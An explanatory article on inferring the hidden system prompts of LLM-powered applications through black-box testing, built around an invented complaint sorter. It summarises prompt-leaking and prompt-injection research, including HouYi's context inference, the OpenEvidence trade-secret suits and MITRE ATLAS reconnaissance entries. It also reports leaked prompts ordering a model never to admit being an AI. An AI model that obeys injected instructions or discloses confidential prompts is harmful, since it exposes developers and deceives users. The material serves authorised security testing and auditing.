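# Inferring the hidden instructions of LLM-powered applications from the outside

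## What an LLM-backed application hides and what its user can see

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and generates more text, one small unit at a time. Most people use LLMs through applications, such as an airline's chatbot, a tool that summarises contracts, or a coding assistant. The same model can power all of these because each application's developer writes a set of instructions, the *system prompt*, which the application places before the user's input every time it calls the model. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares the system prompt to the core program logic of traditional software, and the model to a general-purpose engine that executes it. The comparison is imperfect because the system prompt is ordinary prose and its effect depends on the model that processes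 it.

Users normally see none of this. They can only type input and see the output, which testers call *black-box access*. How much of the hidden instructions a user can infer depends first on what lies between the input and the output.

### An invented complaint sorter

As an invented example, a retailer's support staff might use a tool to sort customer complaints. A tester can see only the tool's screen, which has a box labelled "Paste one customer complaint" with a counter that stops at 1,500 characters. Below the box, a result card has three fields: Summary, Category and Urgency 1–5. A note in small type reads "Personal details are removed before analysis".

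The reader may look behind the screen, where the invented tool has this prompt:

> You sort customer complaints. Summarise the complaint in at most 40 words. Choose one category: Billing, Delivery, Product, Legal or Other. Rate urgency from 1 to 5; give 5 if the complaint mentions a lawyer or regulator. Never suggest compensation.
>
> Complaint: [text from the box]

The last line makes this a *prompt template*, a fixed text with a slot into which the application inserts the user's input. The application also has conventional code that rejects input that is too long and removes names before sending the text to the model. When the model responds, this code restricts the values that reach the card to the five categories and whole numbers from 1 to 5.

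Code therefore enforces some of the rules, while others appear only in the prompt. The invented tool doesn't count the words in the summary, so a 43-word summary would go straight to the screen. It doesn't check for offers of compensation either. The note about personal details is only partly accurate, because the code removes names but sends the model any phone number typed into the box.

Real system prompts are usually much longer than these forty or so words. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) collected 407 leaked, reconstructed or officially published prompts from 62 vendors. Prompts for narrow or embedded assistants, the kind most like the invented tool, averaged 1,368 words, while those for chat assistants averaged 5,630. A rough automatic classifier assigned about 58% of the words to tools and operating procedure and about 5% to safety policy.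 Most of these texts come from leaks whose accuracy nobody has confirmed, so the figures indicate proportions at best.

### One request, from box to card

Suppose a member of staff pastes this into the invented tool:

> I'm Dana Whitfield. My washing machine came eleven days late with a dented door. If nobody replies this week, you will hear from my lawyer.

The code counts the characters, lets the text through and deletes the name. It then inserts the remaining text into the prompt's placeholder and sends the combined prompt to the model. Many applications combine text this way. *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the normal architecture, in which the provider writes prompts with placeholders in advance and the model receives the combined text. OpenAI's custom GPTs, assistants that people configure on top of ChatGPT,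 also join a hidden instruction to the user's query before calling the model, according to *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025).

Many applications add more at this stage. Some search a store of documents and paste in the passages that look relevant, which developers call retrieval. Others give the model tools, such as a web search or a booking system. The model can only produce text, as *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) points out, so a "tool call" is generated text that names the tool and its parameters. The surrounding software, which holds the credentials, runs the tool and may pass the result to the model in another call. In the applications that *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) examines, model calls and tool runs alternate in a loop. The invented sorter has neither retrieval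 nor tools and makes one model call per complaint.

Even when an application uses no tools, the text that reaches the model can differ a good deal from what the user typed. Liu and colleagues tried ten commercial applications, and one, anonymised as DecisionAI, rephrased the user's decision before weighing its pros and cons. A tester of such a product sees the combined effect of at least two steps, and the second works only on the rephrased version.

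Next the model generates its output, and code may check that output or restrict it during generation. The second method, called *structured output*, holds the result to a specified type and format. Format matters to developers because other code has to process the result. Mao, He and Chen (2025), in *From Prompts to Templates*, found a required output format or style in 39.7% of the 2,163 templates they drew from open-source projects. Sometimes the output triggers an action, and the user sees only a confirmation. Some of the products that Liu and colleagues tried also limited response time. A slow answer in those products might never appear on the screen, so an empty result is weak evidence of a refusal.

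For the washing machine, the invented tool shows this card:

> **Summary:** Washing machine arrived eleven days late with a dented door. Customer will involve a lawyer if nobody replies this week.
> **Category:** Delivery
> **Urgency:** 5

The card shows no reason for the 5. Someone who saw only the card could attribute it to the delay, the dent, the deadline or the lawyer. The category is also less clear-cut than it looks, because Product or even Legal would have been defensible and the prompt has no rule for complaints that fit more than one category.

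### The notation, and what a tester observes

A compact way to write all this is

Y = f(S + U)

where S is the system prompt, U the user's input, f the model and Y its output. The plus sign means joining two texts end to end. The formula follows Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Prompt Elements*, who use slightly different symbols. They spell out what f does: it generates Y one unit at a time, each conditioned on S, on U and on everything generated so far.

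The formula simplifies in several ways that matter to a tester. First, f is usually not a strict function, because the model samples each unit from a range of likely ones, so the same S + U can yield a different Y on another run. For this reason, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, treat a prompt as fixing a distribution of outputs, and they took three samples per question.

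The plus sign is also a little misleading, because providers train their models to give some parts of the joined text priority over others. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's published rules for model behaviour, assigns every instruction a level of authority, and the model should follow the higher-level instruction when two conflict. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes the usual order as the system prompt first, then the user's message, then text returned by tools. So if Dana Whitfield's complaint had ended with a demand for a refund, the invented tool's ban on suggesting compensation should still hold. This isn't guaranteed, because the model has only been trained to tend to follow that order, and no code enforces it.

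The formula leaves out the code that runs before and after f. The tester knows U as typed, before the code removes any names, and sees the card after the code has enforced its five categories. The tester can't see S, the model's identity and settings, any retrieved text, or the raw Y. If the raw Y contained a sixth category and the code replaced it with Other, the card would show Other.

*A Theory of Black-Box Tests* (2020) shows that no number of black-box tests can demonstrate the absence of a behaviour. A system capable of every possible behaviour could have produced whatever a tester has observed so far, so the observations cannot rule it out. With the invented sorter, a tester who has seen a hundred cards without an offer of compensation may reasonably suspect a rule against such offers. But a model that offers compensation once in a thousand complaints would probably also produce a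 hundred cards without one.

### Input as a question, input as data

Complaints often contain questions. If a customer writes "Where is my refund?", a support chatbot that receives this text as U would try to answer it. The invented sorter should instead return a card with the category Billing and a summary saying that the customer is asking about a refund. U is the same in both cases but S differs, so the chatbot treats U as a question to answer and the sorter treats it as data to analyse.

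Liu and colleagues found both kinds among their ten applications. An interview tool treated "What is your favorite color?" as a question and replied, while DecisionAI treated whatever the user typed as a decision to weigh. The second kind seems to be at least as common as the first, though the evidence is indirect. In the templates that Mao and colleagues studied, 24.5% had a slot for a user's question and 50.9% had one for material to process, such as a report or a piece of code. A template can have both, and the material need not come from the user. The projects date from January 2024 or earlier, and a language model did the sorting, with 81% accuracy on a sample of 80.

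This matters because testers naturally start by asking the application about itself, and in doing so they assume it is of the first kind. If a tester types a question into the invented sorter, it returns a card about the question instead of answering it.

The boundary between instructions and data is soft, however. The model receives S + U as a single text, and only the wording of S and the model's training mark U as data. In the ten-application trial, the applications mostly treated instructions in U as content to analyse. The same researchers then designed inputs that got past this treatment in 31 of 36 applications. Those applications used 2023 models, so the count is weak evidence about current products, but the underlying weakness comes from joining S and U.

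### Three things a tester might recover

"Finding out the system prompt" can mean recovering its exact text, recovering its meaning, or finding a different prompt that makes the model behave the same way. People confuse these goals, though they require quite different evidence.

Ordinary outputs are poor evidence of a system prompt's exact wording, since many wordings have the same effect. Qian and colleagues wrote two prompts for a tool that polishes prose, similar in intent but phrased differently, and tested both on the sentence "The city was nice and fun". With either prompt, the model returned one formal rewrite and offered to develop it further, whereas with no system prompt it returned several rewrites in casual, poetic and other tones. An observer could easily tell from these outputs that the tool had a system prompt, and roughly what it was for, but not which of the two it was.

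Real-world prompts show the same gap between wording and meaning. Patsakis and colleagues compared 95 of their prompts pair by pair and found only a weak correlation (r = 0.175) between shared phrases and similarity of meaning. The prompts of two coding agents, Devin and Amp, scored 0.915 for similarity of meaning but only 0.014 for shared text.

For the last of the three, Qian and colleagues give a definition. A substitute prompt Ŝ, running on some model f̂ that need not be the original one, succeeds if

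f̂(Ŝ + U) ≈ f(S + U) for any input U.

What a match proves depends on how strictly the "≈" and the "any" are read. Chen and colleagues say only that functionally equivalent prompts elicit "comparable task behavior", which is a more demanding standard for some tasks than for others. They found that the choice of prompt accounts for 24.4% of the variation in outputs on average, but 42.9% on a set of school mathematics problems and 1.7% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions with standard answers. On questions like MMLU's, almost any prompt is "equivalent" to almost any other, so a match proves very little.

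Instructions that produce the same behaviour can also differ in meaning. If "Never suggest compensation" in the invented sorter were replaced with "Describe the complaint and give no advice", the cards would come out the same for nearly every complaint. Yet the first instruction is a policy about money and the second is a remark about style. That difference would matter a great deal to somebody investigating how the retailer treats its customers, but not to a competitor who wanted to copy the tool.

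### Why developers hide prompts, and who wants to know them

One common reason for hiding a prompt is that a good one takes work to write but is easy to copy. Yang and colleagues call system prompts a critical form of intellectual property, and Qian and colleagues point to marketplaces where people trade prompts, such as PromptBase, which has more than 350,000 users. The other common reason is security. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AISPA*, accept that secrecy is partly legitimate because it protects against people who craft inputs to override the developer's instructions, and the security organisation OWASP lists leaked system prompts among the top risks for LLM applications.

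Their main argument, though, is for independent review. They examined 3,249 instructions from the prompts of 88 commercial products and judged that about 40% of the products had at least one instruction that worked against users' interests, such as an order never to admit to being an AI. This judgement is partly subjective, but that order is hard to defend, and users have no direct way to discover it.

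Users seem to want some transparency about system prompts. In a survey of 109 people by Neumann and colleagues, 89% wanted it, but only 27% wanted to see the full text, and 73% accepted that publishing the prompts carries a real security risk. The sample was small, and most respondents used AI at least several times a week.

Voluntary publication is of limited help. Patsakis and colleagues compared the prompts Anthropic publishes for five Claude models with leaked versions. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215, and most of the extra text was about tools. If the leaks are roughly faithful (in four of the five pairs they contained 76% to 94% of the official text), most of the working instructions stayed private. Prompts also change quickly. Neumann and colleagues trace several edits to the prompt of xAI's Grok within one week in July 2025, and *Prompt Governance?*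 (2026) identifies such frequent revision as an obstacle for auditors who need to know which version was active on a given day.

Testers want to know the rules because without them they cannot tell a fault from intended behavior. Suppose the invented sorter receives a complaint about a loose kettle lid from a customer who adds that her sister, a lawyer, loves the shop. The prompt assigns urgency 5 to any complaint that mentions a lawyer, so the card shows 5. A tester who does not know the rule sees a trivial complaint at the top of the queue and may spend the afternoon looking for a fault in the model, when the fault is in one line of the prompt.

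## Permission, law and the aim of the test

Before looking for the rule behind the kettle complaint, a tester has to find out who can permit the search. In this invented example, the retailer owns the sorter and its prompt, but another company probably runs the model and a third may host the application, each with its own terms. Even if the retailer gave permission, the model's provider could suspend the retailer's account if the test inputs broke the provider's rules. When Yang and colleagues sent adversarial queries to 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms, they reported the leaks to both the platforms and the developers.

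### What to settle in writing

Permission can come from a letter from the owner or from a bug bounty (a standing public offer to pay for reports of flaws) with a published scope that lists what outsiders may test. Most importantly, a letter should state whether the owner allows attempts to make the tool disclose its prompt, or only ordinary complaints and a close look at the cards. The wording "test our complaint tool" alone leaves this unclear. The letter should also name the accounts, the dates and the person to call if something goes wrong.

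Sending even harmless inputs by script can breach an application's terms of use. OpenEvidence, which makes a medical chatbot, relies partly on a term against access through scripts, bots and similar tools in its *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) against a competitor. In *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*, the law firm Steptoe advises developers to adopt terms against reverse engineering, automated scraping, bulk collection of outputs and prompt injection (inputs crafted to override the developer's instructions). Testers should expect such clauses, and the owner should specify in its letter which ones it waives.

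Rate limits can make the method very slow. OpenEvidence gives the general public two questions a week. Yang and colleagues submitted each query ten times, which would take five weeks per query at that rate. It is better to ask the owner for a test account with a higher limit than to open more accounts, which OpenEvidence accused its competitor of doing under false names. In the case of the sorter, a test account would also keep made-up complaints out of the queue that staff work through.

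The complaints should be made up, since real ones would needlessly send customers' details to the model. The leaked prompt may still contain other people's data. Yang and colleagues found personal details of the developer in 2.9% of the leaked prompts they examined and access secrets in 1.6%. The prompt of one popular travel planner included the key to a mapping service. A tester who finds such a key should not try it, even to see whether it works, because that would mean entering a third party's system without permission. The tester should stop, note where the key appeared, tell the owner privately so that they can replace it, and keep no spare copies.

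### OpenEvidence against Pathway Medical

The best-known legal dispute over a hidden prompt began in February 2025, when OpenEvidence sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor, and its co-founder Louis Mullie in a federal court in Massachusetts. OpenEvidence alleged that Mullie had registered with the identification number of a real clinician in Florida, because only healthcare professionals get unlimited use of its chatbot. It also alleged that in November 2024 he entered dozens of queries, disguised as medical questions, to make the chatbot disclose its system prompt. The claims included trade-secret misappropriation, computer fraud, circumvention of copyright protection, breach of contract and unfair competition.

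Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the federal statute behind the first claim, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. It must also have economic value because others don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. The owner must also show that someone acquired the secret by improper means, or disclosed or used it without consent. OpenEvidence had a fair case on secrecy measures because it said only a handful of its employees could see the prompt. It had much less to show on acquisition, alleging only "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for what a party believes without direct knowledge, that Pathway had obtained some or all of the prompt.

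Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) describes the episode as one 15-minute chat in which the chatbot kept replying that the question was outside its scope, and argues that the statute does not cover failed attempts. It adds that OpenEvidence has not identified any secret because it has not shown the court its prompt, even under seal. As for the registration, Pathway says that Mullie, a Canadian doctor, has no American identification number and used his real name, and that OpenEvidence's own engineering lead posed as a physician to try Pathway's product.

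Pathway also called OpenEvidence's terms "browsewrap", meaning terms intended to bind a site's users even though they are never asked to accept them, and said such terms are unenforceable under Massachusetts law. This looks like one of its weaker arguments, because it depends on what an unregistered visitor sees and Mullie had registered.

The court has not ruled on whether prompt injection is an improper means of acquiring a trade secret. Doximity, which OpenEvidence was suing over similar conduct, bought Pathway, and in October 2025 OpenEvidence withdrew the Pathway suit to pursue its allegations in the Doximity suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). The defendants in the Doximity suit had argued that a prompt cannot be secret if any member of the public can ask for it. As Steptoe recounts, OpenEvidence responded by dropping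 its trade-secret and copyright claims. The judge found its contract claims plausible enough to survive another motion to dismiss, but did not decide whether they were proved. On 15 October 2026 the three companies told the judge that they had settled in principle, as Manganis reported in *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle* (2026). Completing the settlement would end the case.

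### Ordinary use and deceptive queries

In its complaint against Pathway, OpenEvidence accepted that companies may study a competitor's outputs. It compared this to a soda maker buying and tasting a competitor's drink, and compared prompt injection to sneaking onto the competitor's premises for the recipe. The Act partly supports the comparison, because it treats misrepresentation as an improper means but not reverse engineering. A tester who pastes fifty ordinary complaints into the sorter and works out from the cards that mentioning a lawyer raises the urgency is doing the equivalent of tasting the soda.

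A deceptive query is harder to classify. It resembles misrepresentation, but it deceives a program, and lawyers disagree about the legal consequences. Gershenson and Pope (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, think that whatever a system reveals to a curious user with legitimate credentials could well count as readily ascertainable, and so not as a trade secret. They also think courts may treat injection either as improper, especially where the terms of use forbid it, or as another kind of reverse engineering. In their view, the credentials matter as well as the wording of the query, so someone who asks openly through an honest account is in a better legal position than someone who asks the same thing under a false name.

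The Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law also asks whether terms that prohibit reverse engineering can turn an otherwise lawful method into an improper one. If so, even the fifty ordinary complaints might be a problem under trade-secret law. The tester may have broken a contract even if the method remains proper.

OpenEvidence's third suit shows that a company can bring a contract claim over work based only on outputs. OpenEvidence accused Veracity-Health of asking more than 600 tailored questions and using the answers to build a model that mimicked its own. According to Steptoe, it sued for breach of contract, false advertising and unfair competition, but made no trade-secret claim, perhaps because anyone can observe a product's outputs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reported that the parties settled. The suit is in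 some tension with the soda comparison, which implied that outputs were acceptable to use. OpenEvidence would presumably answer that Veracity-Health used them to make a copy, whereas a benchmark only makes comparisons.

Computer-fraud law is a separate risk, and a recent ruling has narrowed it a little. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that when Perplexity's AI agent visited Amazon's site on a user's behalf, the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the ruling depends on its facts and leaves contract claims open. The ruling seems to offer little protection to a tester who has an agent submit the inputs, because on this reasoning the tester accesses the system.

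### The same tool, tested for different reasons

How much of this matters depends on the tester's aim. Suppose the retailer hires a security tester to find out what a hostile customer could do to the sorter through the text of a complaint. The tester has to send hostile inputs, which requires explicit permission. If the tester has that permission and stays within scope, the retailer has little reason to object. The retailer can also show the tester the real prompt afterwards, so the tester can check the inferences directly against it.

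A consumer group might want to know whether the sorter treats some customers worse than others. It needs to know what the hidden rules mean and do, but not their exact wording, so submitting a large and varied set of ordinary complaints suits it better than trying to extract the instructions. Extraction would add legal risk, and the extracted text might be inaccurate. The group may well have to work without permission, since a company with something to hide is unlikely to grant it. Its main legal risk would then be a contract claim.

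In the European Union, the law sometimes offers another way to get information about a system. Steptoe points to case law confirming a person's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company processes their data, even if the company invokes trade secrets. The right covers people subject to certain automated decisions, and it is unclear whether placing a complaint in a queue would count as one.

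A competitor has the least freedom to test. It may compare the sorter's summaries with those of its own product if the terms allow it. Reproducing the sorter would require far more outputs, which makes a breach of the terms more likely, and the competitor would use what it learned in a product that takes the retailer's customers. Unfair-competition claims exist for this situation. The competitor's inputs might be identical to the consumer group's, so it helps both to write down their purpose before starting.

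### Safe harbours and bounties

A researcher without a letter of permission can look for a *safe harbour*, a company's public promise not to sue or suspend people who test its systems in good faith and within stated limits. The promise binds only the company that makes it. If the sorter's model provider offered one, it would cover research on the provider's own systems, but the retailer could still object. The courts have not created a general safe harbour either, and Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) warns developers not to treat the Ninth Circuit's ruling as one.

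The Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, and some researchers feared that this might cover adversarial prompts. In 2024 the US Copyright Office concluded that the ban does not inhibit research that uses such prompts to get around an AI system's safeguards. Pathway Medical cited this conclusion in its defence, but it does not address contracts or trade secrets.

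Bug bounty programs can cover less than researchers would like. Yang and colleagues quote OpenAI's policy that model safety issues "do not fit well within a bug bounty program" because they are not discrete bugs that can be fixed directly. A leaked prompt is hard to classify under that policy because it comes from the model's behaviour but may contain a working key, which is an ordinary security flaw with an obvious fix. Alibaba and Baidu, by contrast, classed the leaks that Yang and colleagues reported as medium-severity vulnerabilities. Companies can change these policies at any time, so a tester should read the current version and keep a dated copy.

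### What to tell the developer

A useful report keeps what the tester saw apart from what the tester concluded. For the invented sorter it might read:

> On 12 October, we used the test account to submit a made-up complaint about a loose kettle lid ten times, and the card showed urgency 2 each time. We then added a sentence saying that the customer's sister is a lawyer and submitted it ten more times, and the card showed urgency 5 each time. We infer that an instruction raises the urgency of complaints that mention a lawyer. We are confident that the added sentence makes the difference, but less sure how far the rule extends, because we tried no other legal terms. If we are right, trivial complaints can go ahead of dangerous ones, and any customer who learns of the rule can jump the queue.

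The date matters because the developer may have changed the prompt since. Exact counts are better than "always", which would claim too much. Even if the added sentence raised the urgency only three times in four, it would do so in all ten trials in about 6% of such tests (0.75 to the tenth power).

Yang and colleagues set a usable standard for reporting a suspected prompt leak. They asked the developer whether the text was genuine if they could reach them. Otherwise, the content had to be consistent in at least seven of ten repeats, and two researchers who reviewed the logs separately had to agree. The second method is weaker because a model can repeat the same invented text seven times, so a report that relies on it should express less confidence and ask the developer to confirm.

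The tester should describe the harm as depending on the inference, though often only part of it does. In the sample report, the kettle lid goes to the top of the queue whether the cause is a line in the prompt, a rule in the code or a habit of the model. If the tester guessed the cause wrongly, the developer still has to fix the queue, but must look elsewhere for the fault.

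## Reading the interface and the documented examples

Once permission is settled, the quickest way to learn about a hidden prompt is to read what the application already displays. An *interface cue* is anything visible before the user submits input that suggests how the application processes it. Reading a label takes seconds, reading a help page takes minutes, and searching the files on one's own computer can take a day. The letter of permission should cover that search.

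Sometimes the prompt is public. xAI let users read the system prompts of its chatbot Grok, and in February 2025 several users noticed a new instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), the company blamed an employee acting without approval and removed the instruction. Inferring that rule from Grok's answers alone would have taken far more work. Published prompts can be incomplete, though, as the comparison of Anthropic's official and leaked texts suggested.

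### Cues on the screen

The label on the invented sorter's box, "Paste one customer complaint", is a fair sign that the prompt treats the text as data to analyse. The label "Ask a question" would suggest that the prompt treats it as a question to answer. Labels are only moderate evidence, because the person who wrote the label may never have seen the prompt, and a program that collects questions may only sort them and pass them to staff. Many applications also show grey placeholder text inside an empty box, which is often more useful than the label because it tends to be an example of the input the developer had in mind.

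The counter stops at 1,500 characters, or roughly 250 words. Current models accept far longer texts, so the limit is almost certainly the retailer's choice. The retailer may have wanted to save money, keep out whole email threads or fit a database field, and none of these reasons reveals much about the prompt. A tester also can't tell from the counter where the limit is enforced. Sometimes only the page in the browser enforces it, and the server would accept a longer text from any other program. In the invented tool, the application's code does check the length.

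The result card is more informative. It has three separate fields, including an urgency rating from 1 to 5, so some part of the application must divide the output, probably through structured output. The card is strong evidence about the format but little else. It doesn't show what makes a message a 5, or whether code or the prompt keeps the rating between 1 and 5. It also doesn't show that a language model sets the rating. Software ranked messages by keyword long before LLMs, so a developer could have kept an old ranking program and used the model only for the summary.

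A sample output, if the provider displays one, shows details that field names don't, such as the tone and length of a summary. But the provider may have picked the best of twenty runs or used output from an earlier version, or a copywriter may have written the sample without running the tool. If the provider also shows the sample's input, a tester can submit that input several times and compare the results with the sample. If the sample ends with a cheerful line that never appears in ten attempts, it is poor evidence about the current prompt.

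Seeing an error message usually requires a submission, though an empty one may be enough. A fixed sentence that appears at once probably comes from ordinary code that ran before the model, while a refusal whose wording changes between attempts probably comes from the model itself. Messages about server failures are much harder to interpret. When Liu and colleagues gave DecisionAI, the decision-weighing tool, one of their more complex inputs, it rephrased the input, stalled, returned "Server Internal Error" and still used up a credit. The cause could have been a time limit, a crash or an output that failed a format check. The lost credit shows only that the application charges for failed attempts.

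### Help pages, privacy notices and API documentation

Help pages describe the task in the provider's own words and occasionally reveal a rule. If the retailer had a page telling staff that legal threats go to the top of the queue, a tester would have most of the explanation for the kettle complaint without submitting anything. But a help page may be out of date, because a developer can change a prompt in a minute and updating the page is often somebody else's job, so its date is worth recording. Marketing text is even weaker evidence, since a slogan such as "understands every complaint" is compatible with almost any prompt.

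Privacy notices can help the tester identify f, the model in the formula Y = f(S + U). Companies often use these notices to list the other firms that handle personal data, and the list may include the one that runs the model. Knowing the provider narrows down the candidates, which helps later when the tester wants a comparable model to experiment on. It rarely identifies the exact model, because a provider may offer a dozen models and the list may be out of date.

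A notice may also describe processing that happens before the model call, as the sorter's partly inaccurate small print does. A description of a removal step is better evidence that the step exists than of what it removes.

API documentation explains how other programs can use a service. It lists field names, permitted values, limits and error codes, and it is usually the most reliable text a provider publishes, because errors in it can break customers' software. Documentation for a public version of the sorter would probably list all five categories. But the web page and the API may use different prompts, and the documentation seldom explains how the model chooses among the permitted values.

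### Prompts in files on the user's device

Some developers deliver the prompt itself to the user. When a model runs on the user's device, its prompt normally has to be there too. A website can also send prompts to the browser, where anyone who opens the page's code can read them.

The best-documented case of the first kind dates from August 2024. A Reddit user, devanxd2000, searched the system files of a test version of Apple's operating system, macOS 15.1, and found what looked like the prompts for its AI features. They were in JSON files, which hold structured data as plain text. Tsai recounts in *Apple’s Hidden AI Prompts* that they included instructions for suggested replies in Apple's mail program and for the Memories feature in its photo program. Android Authority explained that a single model powers the writing features, and their outputs differ in length, tone and style because each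 feature has its own hidden prompt. A user comparing those outputs might easily have guessed that Apple had several models.

The files also showed how the prompts were built. Willison (2024), in *macOS 15.1 Beta 1*, reproduced one whose name ends in "MailReplyLongFormRewrite", which roughly describes its purpose. The file is a prompt template, because it begins with a placeholder for the marker that opens the system's part of the text.

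Still, the files left much unclear. Willison had assumed that Apple handled tasks such as summarising with "adapters", small add-ons that a developer trains to specialise a model. He first took the prompts as evidence against this, then added a correction noting that a developer can train an adapter to work with a particular prompt, so Apple may be using both. Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence-Related Instructions* raises a more basic doubt about whether the files directly represented the instructions behind what users see.

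Even a prompt known to be in use may not describe the output well. Apple's files included an instruction not to hallucinate, or make things up. According to Heise's *AI*, some experts questioned whether a model can reliably follow such an instruction. A tester can learn from it what Apple wanted, but very little about how often the model makes things up.

In the second case, Grok's website exposed the prompts for a set of AI personas in August 2025, as reported in 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*. The personas included a romantic anime character, a doctor, a therapist and a conspiracy theorist. The conspiracy theorist's prompt instructed the model to hold wild theories about everything and to keep the user engaged with follow-up questions. An entry in the OECD's public register of AI incidents, *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas* (2025),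 treats the prompts as evidence of intentional design choices.

That seems right about the developers' intentions, but text in a page's code may not affect any user. Social Media Today described the conspiracy theorist as still in development and listed the therapist among personas that xAI was reportedly working on. The therapist may have been further along. iwirednews' *Grok cant decide if its therapist companion is a therapist or not* (2025) describes a visible disclaimer that Grok is "not a therapist" and a hidden prompt that set it up as an authority on mental health. This is a weak source, because it is a blog's repost of a news article. If its account is accurate, a tester who inferred the prompt from the disclaimer would have concluded nearly the opposite of the truth.

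A prompt in a delivered file is strong evidence that a developer wrote it, but weaker evidence that the application uses it now. The prompt may be outdated, belong to an unreleased feature, or be supplemented by instructions on the server. A tester can submit trial inputs to see whether the live feature behaves as the prompt implies. If it does, the tester can use the file to check prompts extracted by other means. Most hosted tools, like the sorter, keep the prompt on the server, so a search may find only category names and error messages.

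### The testing guides

Security organisations have catalogued many of these places to look. The American research organisation MITRE maintains *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems. Version 2026.07 has a heading for reconnaissance, which means gathering information to plan later steps. PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy, lists eight techniques under that heading, including searching the target's own websites for technical details of its AI products and searching app stores for applications with AI components.

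MITRE separates these searches from "active scanning", in which the attacker interacts with the target. One of its examples of active scanning is emailing a company's service address and checking the replies for signs that an AI agent manages the inbox. The distinction is also useful to an authorised tester, because the owner's logs will record a submission that provokes an error message, and the submission counts against any rate limit, whereas reading a label or a help page involves no test input.

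MITRE's ATLAS entry *Extract LLM System Prompt* also covers attackers who take the prompt from a configuration file instead of inducing the model to reveal it. In April 2026 MITRE added an entry on the configuration files of AI agents, which can contain system prompts, lists of tools and credentials for other services. Another entry, on discovering an LLM's "system information", covers the prompt's text, keywords that name available functions, and the special characters that separate parts of the model's input.

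PromptRiskDB shows that the catalogue lists that last entry under "discovery" rather than reconnaissance, so a tester who reads only the reconnaissance heading would miss the entry closest to the task. MITRE associates discovery with an attacker who has already broken in. This fits a company network better than a public chatbot, where anyone with an account can ask questions immediately.

OWASP (2025) published the first version of its *AI Testing Guide* in November 2025, with 32 tests across four layers: the application, the model, the infrastructure and the data. One test concerns prompt disclosure, but none has reconnaissance in its title, possibly because reconnaissance is already part of conventional penetration testing, which OWASP's related document, *AI security testing*, leaves to other resources. The guide's division into layers is more useful at this stage, because a visible limit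 or an error may come from any of them.

### HouYi and the provider's own examples

The ATLAS entries mostly list places to look. In 2023, Liu and colleagues introduced an early systematic method for turning what one finds there into a description of the hidden prompt. It is the first stage of HouYi, an attack tool they designed after existing techniques mostly failed in a pilot.

For the pilot they chose ten commercial applications, two from each of five categories: chatbots, writing assistants, code assistants, business analysis and creative generation. They combined three known kinds of prompt injection with three simple requests, one of which was to repeat the prompt, and tried each combination five times. The request to repeat the prompt failed in all ten applications. The two chatbots complied with the other requests, but answering requests is what chatbots are for. A tool that generates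 web pages produced one containing the requested words in four of five attempts, which the researchers also considered weak evidence, since making web pages is its normal function. (Their introduction counts partial successes on two applications, although their results mark three.)

Liu and colleagues gave three reasons for the failures. Some applications treated the input as data, some enforced a format on input or output, and some worked in several steps with a time limit on each. They called treating input as data the key reason, but didn't count how many failures each reason explained. Further trials on the web-page generator suggested that its model was vulnerable to injection and that the required output format kept the result off the screen. A normal-looking screen is therefore limited evidence that the model behaved normally.

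The first stage of HouYi, *context inference*, begins with the application's documentation and usage examples. The tool extracts example questions from them, submits these to the application and records each input with its output. It then gives the collected pairs to a language model, which answers three questions:

- What is the application's core purpose?
- What kind of questions do users put to it?
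- Do the inputs and outputs follow a particular format?

The tool keeps the answers as ordinary prose and uses them in later stages. Liu and colleagues found the procedure easy to apply and repeat, and called the result a valuable approximation that might not match the real context perfectly. Products have changed since 2023, but the three questions are still a sensible place to start.

The provider's examples are inputs that the application should handle properly, so an odd result is informative, and using them is unlikely to upset the owner. But a provider chooses examples to show the product working as intended. Suppose the retailer published five sample complaints about late parcels and wrong sizes. Context inference would correctly show that the sorter classifies complaints, takes one at a time and returns three fields. It would not reveal the rule about lawyers, because no example mentions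 a lawyer.

The three questions also produce only one explanation. For example, a language model that reads five summaries of about 30 words each may report a 30-word limit, even if the summaries are short only because the complaints they summarize were short.

### From the screen to a table of hypotheses

A tester can guard against this by writing a rival explanation next to each guess, together with an observation that would decide between them. For the invented sorter, the screen alone supports a table like this one:

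| Cue | Hypothesis | Rival explanation | Deciding observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paste one customer complaint" | The prompt treats the text as data | The tool also answers questions, and the label is only advice to staff | Submit a complaint that consists of a question. The card either describes the question or answers it. |
| Counter stops at 1,500 characters | The server rejects longer text | Only the browser enforces the limit | If the owner allows it, send a longer text without using the page. The server either rejects it or returns a card. |
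| Summary field | The prompt limits the summary's length | Short complaints naturally produce short summaries | Submit complaints of increasing length and detail. A limit should make the summaries level off, while without one they should keep growing. |
| Category field | The tool chooses from a fixed list | The model invents a suitable label each time | Submit several unusual complaints. A fixed list should produce repeated labels or a catch-all, and free choice should produce new ones. |
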